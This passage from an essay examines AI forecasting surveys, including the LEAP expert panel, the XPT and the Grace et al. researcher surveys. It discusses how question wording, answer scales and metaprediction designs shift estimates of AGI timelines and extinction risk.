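In June 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers five or six questions about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The first three rounds drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments.

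The organisers sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Of the roughly 4,000 people on their lists, only about 7% completed a survey. Experts who take part get $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29, so some of the apparent difference in knowledge between the groups may be due to time spent.

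To test the worry about effective altruism, LEAP's organisers compared respondents with the people they had invited. People with ties to the movement made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of invitees, while staff at the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts how much each respondent counts until the sample matches the invitees on each trait. The weighted results hardly differed from the raw ones.

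This is good evidence that the movement's members didn't distort LEAP's forecasts. It is weaker evidence about the XPT, because LEAP's early questions were about AI progress and adoption, while the XPT dispute was about extinction. Raking also assumes that the members who replied think like the members who didn't.

In April and May 2026, the organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a date, assuming this happens.

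The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance that the event would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and their 50% date falls in the late 2050s. Panellists were also predicting the panel's future opinion rather than AGI itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how a similar indirect question, about scenarios for AI progress, led LEAP's organisers to misreport their own result.

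Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers to most of LEAP's other questions. Where they differed in the early rounds, experts usually expected more progress, but this pattern has since become less reliable. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. For the next round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050: 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

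The XPT's large gap between experts and superforecasters hasn't reappeared in LEAP. One possible reason is that the superforecasters changed their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists twice rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. But LEAP's experts are also a different mix from the XPT's, with many economists and policy specialists. And the XPT's gap was largest for extinction, a much more extreme event than the arrival of AGI or an accident with 50 deaths.

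Agreement between the groups doesn't make them right. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of the 15 problems, but it matched the 2030 forecast about five years early.

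### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for solving each of seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. In August and September of that year, LEAP's panellists estimated the probability that AI would solve one of the problems or "substantially assist" in solving it. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

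AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed. Other forecasters were also surprised. In 2023, the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 17 people in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, although that question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

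Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts here, with medians for 2030 of 20.4% and 20.5%. People who gave low forecasts often argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or said that current AI couldn't produce the new concepts that such problems need. Arguing from base rates is standard practice in superforecasting, but here it led to forecasts that were too low.

Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only if the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which it does only when at least two years have passed since publication. A solution therefore had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, gave 2% for 2027 for this reason, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave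 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The Riemann proof can't count before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% will score better than the median expert's 10%, even though AI had helped solve a problem by the end of 2026. Many of the experts probably forecast progress in mathematics and ignored the rules on when a proof counts. The outcome for 2030 depends on how quickly the institute moves, and on whether five specialist mathematicians would judge that the AI's contribution was important and that the proof was unlikely without it. Tournaments reward the skill of reading rules carefully, but that skill doesn't help anyone judge how quickly AI will improve.

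### Forecasters with much shorter timelines

Some groups expect advanced AI far sooner than LEAP's panel does. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. LEAP's experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though LEAP's definition of AGI is mostly easier to meet.

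AI improved quickly in the six months between the two forecasts, which may account for some of the difference. The AI Futures forecast relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. But it comes from a handful of people who work on AI forecasting because they think rapid progress matters. LEAP's organisers can compare their respondents with the people they invited, but no such comparison is possible for a group that formed around a shared concern.

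In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared its staff's views of AI with the public's. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mostly over how quickly it would improve.

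Anthropic's staff might know something that the public doesn't, since they see models before release. They also chose to work at an AI company and have a financial stake in its success. A comparison between staff and the public can't separate these explanations. LEAP's panellists from the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as its economists and computer scientists, which suggests that working in the industry doesn't by itself produce very short timelines. But only 8% of LEAP's respondents worked at a top AI company, so it is weak evidence about those companies' staff.

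### Does a good record carry over?

One way to choose between groups is to trust whichever has done best on short-run questions, as Murphy and colleagues suggest. There are three arguments for this. Superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting, so they weren't merely lucky. Good habits, such as checking definitions and imagining how a forecast could fail, work on any subject. And the alternatives, a person's credentials or confidence, are poor guides to accuracy.

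The case against relying on forecasters' track records is that short-run questions mostly reward people for expecting little change. In the XPT, a rule that predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters. Anyone who always follows that rule will have an excellent record until something unprecedented happens, which is when people most need the forecast. Skilled forecasters also depend on past cases, and AI has few useful ones. In 2022, many superforecasters reasonably took AI's long history of hype and disappointment as a base rate, but this led them to underestimate progress over the next three years.

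Defenders of superforecasters reply that extinction also depends on whether governments respond, how wars unfold and whether a hostile system could reach everyone, and that AI researchers have no special knowledge of these things. This is a fair point about the experts' 3% estimate, but it doesn't show that superforecasters can judge a conflict with no precedent.

The XPT found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, and two other sets of results are consistent with this. LEAP's organisers split their public sample by how accurate participants had been in earlier studies, and neither group consistently expected more AI progress.

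The other test comes from a survey in which 421 people, most of whom found it through social media or a newsletter, forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The research group Epoch AI reports that their median forecast was nearly exact on two of five benchmarks. On a test of very hard mathematics, they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. But they predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

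None of these tests is conclusive. A few dozen questions are too few to separate skill from luck very well, and the noise would hide any real link between accuracy and long-run beliefs. Still, if good forecasters had reached a common view about the long-run risk from AI, some sign of it should have appeared by now. A good record is a reason to trust someone's next forecast about something familiar, but so far it hasn't helped to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

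More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over five to eight years have different views about long-term risk. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will look much better, but if he doesn't, the two groups will score almost the same.

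## How the event is worded

Switching between fixed years and fixed probabilities leaves the event itself alone, but new wording can change the event along with the question.

### Every task or every occupation

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about human-level AI in two ways. One group forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), which requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions included an instruction to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

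| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do better and more cheaply | Every task | Every occupation |
| Assumption in the question | Science continues without major disruption | None |
| Questions just before it | None about occupations | Dates for four occupations, then for one of the last to go |
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

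The 50% date for FAOL is 69 years later than the one for HLMI, but it should be no later. An occupation is made up of tasks, and doing the whole job well can itself count as a task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL could even come before HLMI, since many tasks aren't part of any occupation. Earlier forecasts had the same problem, with FAOL 77 years after HLMI in 2016 and 104 years after in 2022. The 2023 respondents also expected machines to do every task before they could do some specific ones, including a surgeon's job, an AI researcher's job and solving a long-standing mathematical problem unaided.

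Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They call it a framing effect to the extent that the two questions describe the same event, but they point to two differences between the questions that might matter.

The first is the assumption about science. A respondent who fears a world war or a ban on AI research can count it against FAOL, but has to ignore it for HLMI. This is a legitimate reason to put FAOL later. Among people who answered in the fixed-year format, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%. Let q be the probability that science escapes major disruption for those 50 years. If the assumption explained the whole gap, the probability of FAOL would be at least q × 50%, so q could be no more than 20%, and the typical respondent would have to think a major disruption at least 80% likely. Multiplying the medians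 of two different groups is rough, but 80% is so far from what most researchers seem to believe that the assumption can only explain a small part of the gap.

The two groups also differed in what they had considered before answering. Before they reached FAOL, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and gave a date for that too. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, with 91 mentions, followed by jobs in the sciences with 77 and in healthcare with 56. Someone who has just written that a job won't be automated until 2100 can hardly put FAOL before 2100. The HLMI group never had to think about the hardest case, even though "every task" includes it.

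This explanation seems more likely, and it would make the gap a framing effect, since thinking about surgeons doesn't change when machines will replace them. Grace and colleagues could test it by putting the FAOL question first for a random half of the respondents. But it doesn't explain why the date for the mathematical problem, a separate item outside the occupation block, also fell after HLMI. People may take "every task" to mean something like "most tasks" unless they are considering a particular hard task.

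The FAOL date of 2116 is harder to defend than the HLMI date, even though the respondents who gave it had thought about the hard cases. A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the HLMI date. Researchers said how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, and extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years. AI has also moved faster since 2023 than the respondents expected.

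Forecasts did shorten by about a third under both wordings between 2022 and 2023. The estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the time until a 50% chance of FAOL fell from 142 years to 93.

### Unpacking

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained how a list of examples can change a judged probability. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Each description brings to mind some amount of evidence, called its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Breaking A into parts, called unpacking, reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid, so the total support for the parts is at least as large as the support for the whole, and usually larger.

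Suppose a researcher's support is 3 for both "machines can do every job by 2060" and "machines still can't do every job in 2060." Her probability for the first is 3/6, or 50%. If she spends five minutes thinking about surgeons and research mathematicians, her support for the second might rise to 6. Her probability that machines can do every job by 2060 would then fall to 3/9, or 33%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

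Tversky and Koehler tested the idea on 120 Stanford students, who estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged the parts and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% as a whole and 53% in parts. The true shares were about 92% and 8%, so unpacking raised an estimate that was too low for natural causes and one that was already too high for unnatural causes.

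Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv a description of one patient and asked each to judge the probability of one of four outcomes, from death during the current hospital stay to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average probabilities for the four outcomes added up to 164%.

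Wording matters a great deal for events that have never happened, because someone has to describe them before anyone can judge them. An organiser who lists five ways a pandemic could start will tend to get a higher probability than one who just writes "a pandemic", and listing five things that could stop it will tend to lower the probability. The occupation questions in the AI survey unpacked the ways full automation could fail to happen, and the forecast date for it moved later, as the theory predicts.

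### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also varied the wording of a question about the extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random.

| What causes it | Respondents | Gave at least 10% | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
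| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The second version is narrower than the first because it covers only loss of control of AI, whereas AI advances could also end humanity if people deliberately used weapons that AI helped them design. Its probability should therefore be no higher, but respondents gave a higher one. The difference of four percentage points is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. The same four points made the median double, because few respondents choose anything between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other as soon as more than half of them give at least 10%. The 2022 round, with about 150 people per question, produced the same pair of medians, which makes chance a somewhat weaker explanation.

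Professional forecasters made this mistake in a cleaner experiment, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). The participants were 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but its average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, and people find an event easier to believe when they are given a reason for it. The wording "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" supplies a reason in much the same way.

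In a fourth question, every respondent assumed that HLMI exists and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Only 38% gave at least 10% to the worst kind. One would expect a figure above 47%, because the category is at least as wide as extinction and disempowerment, and assuming HLMI should make both more likely.

The number of boxes may be part of the reason. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to start by giving every listed option an equal share and then adjust too little. The starting share is 20% with five boxes and 50% for a single question about extinction, which has two implicit boxes, yes and no. Most respondents ended far below both figures, but the starting point could still account for a difference of this size.

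These differences are small beside the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues describe the extinction answers as mostly consistent, which seems fair, since every version gave a median between 5% and 10%. But they showed this only for the wordings they tried, all of which asked for percentages.

### The same answer for a longer period

The 100-year limit in the third extinction question raises a wider problem, which is that people often give nearly the same probability for a short period as for a long one, although an event has more chances to happen in a longer period. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment on this from the forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence. One group estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and another estimated the chance for six months.

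Ordinary forecasters gave a regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. Those answers imply that if it survived the first three months, it would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. The superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. If the risk had stayed constant, a 15% chance over three months would have become 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, over six. Their answers were therefore close to a constant risk, and the small shortfall might even be deliberate, since a regime that gets through a crisis is often safer afterwards. That effect can't explain the ordinary forecasters' implied drop from 40% to less than 2%.

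The ordinary forecasters were probably answering a simpler question, such as how shaky the regime looked, and expressing their answer as a percentage. The length of the period doesn't affect that answer. This habit distorts estimates most when each person sees only one date, because nothing reminds them that a different date would need a different number. Most AI timeline surveys list several dates side by side, which prompts people to give higher numbers for later dates. That makes the answers coherent, but it doesn't show that the number for the first date was sensible.

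The AI researchers took some notice of the 100-year limit. The share giving a probability of at least 10% was 47% without the limit and 41% with it, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. But this is a weak test, because most respondents expected HLMI well within a century, and someone who thinks the danger comes soon after HLMI should give almost the same answer with or without the limit. Comparing limits of 10 and 50 years would be a better test.

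### Three scenarios and no way out

The first survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, included a question that combined several of these problems. Panellists read about three pages describing three scenarios for what AI could do at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the "moderate" scenario, AI could do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis could go anywhere a human driver can. In the "rapid" scenario, AI could compress years of research into days and write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

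Panellists then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for AI progress. In December 2030 the institute will survey the panel, or a similar one, and score the forecasts against the result. Murphy and colleagues published the first results in November 2025 and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

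A few days later Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that the list had no "none of these" option, so panellists who expected AI to stall couldn't say so. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario described enormous progress. Metaculus, for example, didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. A panellist who takes the slow scenario as the minimum may come to think of everything above it as normal.

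One of the report's authors replied that the question was about which scenario would match best, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Some panellists had said that the slow scenario had already happened. More scenarios would also have made a long question longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. Another defender noted that the average expert gave the slow scenario only 28%, so the experts clearly didn't think it required much progress.

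Bouchard had a good answer to that last argument. If the experts had given the slow scenario 95%, someone could have said that they had seen through the framing and reported their real view. Because the argument can be made about any result, it proves nothing. Only giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question could show how much the framing mattered.

A "none of these" option would help, but probably less than it seems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". People who saw the full list gave that last entry about 8%. For another group, the experimenters removed three reasons, which should have raised the entry to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to what the list left out. Scenario writers strongly influence what forecasters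 consider, and a "none of these" option reduces that influence only a little.

Later events have weakened Bouchard's complaint about the floor in at least one respect. AI agents can already handle software jobs as long as those in the slow scenario, four years before the date in the question. The point about the design still stands, because the institute couldn't have known this in 2025.

### Predicting the panel

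The second mistake was harder to see, and Bouchard took several days to notice it. Panellists had predicted a share of votes, but the report presented it as a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal distinguished three questions that the report had conflated: how likely rapid progress is, how likely it is that most panellists will choose "rapid", and what share of them will choose it. Readers care about the first. The institute asked about the share, described the question about most panellists in a footnote, and reported the answers in the main text as if they were probabilities of rapid progress.

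To see why it matters, take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that if progress is rapid, the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid", and that if it isn't, the panel still has a 20% chance of choosing it, because people get carried away. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" has two parts:

- Progress is rapid and the panel chooses "rapid": 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207.
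- Progress isn't rapid and the panel chooses "rapid" anyway: 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154.

They add up to 36%, although she gives rapid progress only a 23% probability. The total can exceed 23% even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid". If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, she should still answer 28%.

The same calculation in reverse shows how little we can learn about her belief from the published figure alone. Let b be her belief, h the panel's chance of choosing "rapid" when progress is rapid, and f its chance of choosing "rapid" when it isn't. Her answer is then m = f + b(h − f), so b = (m − f) / (h − f). If she answers 23% and, as above, puts h at 90% and f at 20%, her belief in rapid progress is 0.03 / 0.70, or about 4%. If she trusts the panel to be right 90% of the time in both directions, it's about 16%. With h at 90% and f at 20%, a person's answer is higher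 than their belief if that belief is below 67%, equal to it at 67%, and lower than it above 67%.

The best prediction of a share also depends on how the organisers score it. Suppose she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second. If the penalty is the squared error, as it was in LEAP, her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by the probability of each case, which is again 36%. If the penalty is the plain size of the error, her best answer is 20%, the share in the more likely case. Hardly anyone works out the best answer in the middle of a 44-minute survey, and titotal suspects that many panellists gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. One panellist, a superforecaster, later admitted to misreading the question.

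The institute corrected the report within weeks. In the revised text, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". This wording matches the question, but if most of the experts misread the question and gave their own probability, the original "a 23% chance" was closer to what they meant. No one can tell how many did, so the figure is hard to use under either wording.

Ezra Karger, who also co-wrote the report, defended the design. In 2030 people will disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute can't mark a direct forecast right or wrong. It can count the panel's votes, which lets it pay for accuracy and learn over the years which groups forecast well. Karger also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. A question about the panel separates Bob's fixed opinion from his prediction of what his colleagues will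 say, which is still useful to know.

These are real advantages, and the first is hard to get any other way for an event as vague as "rapid progress". But the answer still mixes a view about AI with a view about the panel. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and is sure the panel will judge correctly will answer 50%. So will someone who thinks the panel votes at random, whatever they believe about AI. To fix this, titotal proposes asking for the belief directly, then adding a question about the panel that the institute can score. The two answers together would also show how much each expert trusts the panel. Karger also replied that the error affected one question in a report whose five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that.

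*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used the direct version, with nearly the same three scenarios but with respondents giving their own probability for each. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, leaving 38.6% for slow progress, compared with 28% in LEAP's first survey. The direct question may have drawn out more doubt, or these economists may have been more doubtful than LEAP's experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey returned to the rapid scenario and asked for timelines. Neither survey shows how much the metaprediction changed the answers in 2025, because no one has yet given each version to a random half of the same panel.

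## Percentages, odds and very small numbers

Most surveys about unprecedented events ask for a percentage between 0 and 100. That works well for an election, where most sensible answers are far from 0 or 100. For human extinction, sensible people might believe 5%, 0.05% or 0.00005%, and the form they fill in can determine which of these they write.

### Below one per cent

Suppose 100 people each think an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is 0.01%. If the form takes only whole percentages, each has to write 0%, which means impossible, or 1%, which is a hundred times too high. If 90 write 0% and 10 write 1%, the median is 0% and the mean is 0.1%, ten times what everybody believes.

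Even on a form that accepts decimals, answers can't go below zero, so large mistakes about very small probabilities can only be overestimates. If 99 of the 100 people write 0.01% and the last one writes 50% to mean "no idea", the mean becomes 0.51%, about fifty times too high. One such answer doesn't change the median, but a mistake shared by most people would. Rounding down to 0% is also a problem, since a single 0% makes the geometric mean of odds, one way of pooling forecasts, equal to zero.

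People also have little feel for the difference between tiny numbers. Both 0.0001% and 0.01% look like "almost nothing", though the second is 100 times the first, the same ratio as between 100% and 1%. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then overestimate their probability.

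Morris describes an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller forecast as if it were the larger and be much more cautious. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, thinks that people who believe 0.000001% often say 0.001%, because that already sounds as unlikely as anything could be, and that few people make the opposite mistake. If he is right, a forecast of 0.001% is more doubtful than one of 0.000001%, which can probably be taken at face value.

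Skilled forecasters do use fine distinctions well when the numbers are less extreme, as the rounding test on the geopolitical tournament forecasts showed. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author of *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), which studied those forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers improved accuracy most on very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But a tournament with 500 questions is far too small to show whether anyone can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

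### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute accidentally found a much larger effect. In a survey alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), it asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the tournament experts' 6% and well above the superforecasters' 1%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked the same sample the questions in another form. Respondents read ten examples of events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

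| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Percentages and odds are logically equivalent, since any percentage can be rewritten as "1 in X". The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the total in percentages and half of it in odds, so the relative judgement hardly changed.

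People don't seem to have thought through either set of answers. A 5% chance would make extinction 15,000 times as likely as dying from lightning, and the typical respondent rejected that on seeing the lightning figure. But 1 in 15 million is hard to defend too. An asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million before 2100. If such an impact had even a one in ten chance of ending humanity, asteroids alone would account for the whole estimate, leaving no risk from war, disease or AI.

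The design can't show what caused the change, because the second form introduced a new scale and a list of mostly unfamiliar reference points at the same time. Respondents may also have remembered the question from the first survey. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is slightly lower than the 1 in 10 million listed for becoming president, which suggests that the examples influenced the answers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) disagreed about this. One thought that a list full of rare events would have more effect than the switch to odds. Another expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections.

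The first reader proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the answer scale from the effect of the examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer as "1 in X" after seeing common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Together with the two forms the institute has already used, these would cover every combination of scale and examples.

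### Would experts move as far?

One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect than the public. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters also had no trouble giving very small numbers, and their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%.

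The reply was that an effect could be much smaller than the gap of six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and still matter. Suppose that switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The experts' estimate would then be the lower one, and the disagreement that participants spent months of the tournament trying to resolve would almost disappear.

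Experts' existing views also protect less against framing effects than they seem to. Someone who has thought about extinction from AI has usually seen other people's estimates, which are given as percentages. An expert who recalls one of them, such as the 5% in the XPT's briefing, will give a stable answer, but the scale on which somebody first expressed that figure may have influenced it. The large surveys of AI researchers have asked about extinction only in percentages. An easy test would be to have a random half of the next sample answer as "1 in X", without examples.

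### Deaths with known rates

Psychologists first measured this effect on causes of death, for which official statistics give the true figures. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how many Americans died each year from each of about 40 causes. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as heart disease. The true death tolls varied by a factor of about a million, but the average estimates varied by a factor of only about a thousand.

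As a starting point, the researchers told some participants that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were accurate, but those given the electrocution figure generally gave lower estimates for the other causes of death. Both groups used the same scale, so a single example was enough to shift the answers.

In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked in four equivalent ways how deadly various conditions were, and converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected.

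| What participants estimated | Influenza | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people affected | 393 | 10,889 |
| Number of deaths, given the number affected | 6 | 10,475 |
| Survivors for each person who died | 26 | 160 |
| Number of survivors, given the number of deaths | 511 | 21,749 |
| True rate | 1 | 37,500 |

The highest answer is 85 times the lowest for influenza and 136 times the lowest for cancer. No format was best for both. All four groups still ranked cancer, strokes and heart attacks near the top, so people knew roughly which conditions were more dangerous and had trouble only with the absolute numbers. The extinction survey shows the same pattern with a far larger gap. People have heard of friends and relatives who recovered from influenza, but no one has any experience that would limit an estimate of extinction.

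A risk ladder lists or charts familiar risks in order of size so that people can place a new risk among them. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies of whether ladders help people estimate absolute probabilities. Participants estimated unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without a ladder or a set of comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and the comparisons did not weaken this effect. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more common hazards less.

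This is the closest anyone has come to separating the effects of the two changes in the extinction survey, the new scale and the comparison risks. Both seem to have contributed, since changing the scale moved the estimates even when people could see comparison risks, and the comparisons lowered the highest estimates. Adding a list of examples to a percentage question therefore won't make its answers match those from an odds question.

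### Equal shares of the boxes

The number of answer boxes also matters. Fox and Clemen found that when people divide 100% among several outcomes, they start from equal shares and adjust too little. People's answers therefore depend on how the organiser has divided up the possibilities, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose a form has n boxes and k of them cover the event in question. The starting share is k/n, and the expert gives it a weight w, so that

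reported probability = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × belief.

Take two experts forecasting whether any pandemic before 2050 will kill more than 100 million people. One believes the chance is 1% and the other 40%, and both give the starting share a weight of only 10%.

| Boxes on the form | Starting share | Expert who believes 1% | Expert who believes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, one of them above 100 million | 50% | 5.9% | 41% |
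| Five, one of them above 100 million | 20% | 2.9% | 38% |
| Ten, one of them above 100 million | 10% | 1.9% | 37% |
| Five, three of them above 100 million | 60% | 6.9% | 42% |

The second expert's answer barely changes. The first expert's is always too high and more than triples between the lowest and the highest row. An organiser who adds extra boxes for the worst outcomes, out of an interest in disasters, will get higher probabilities for them.

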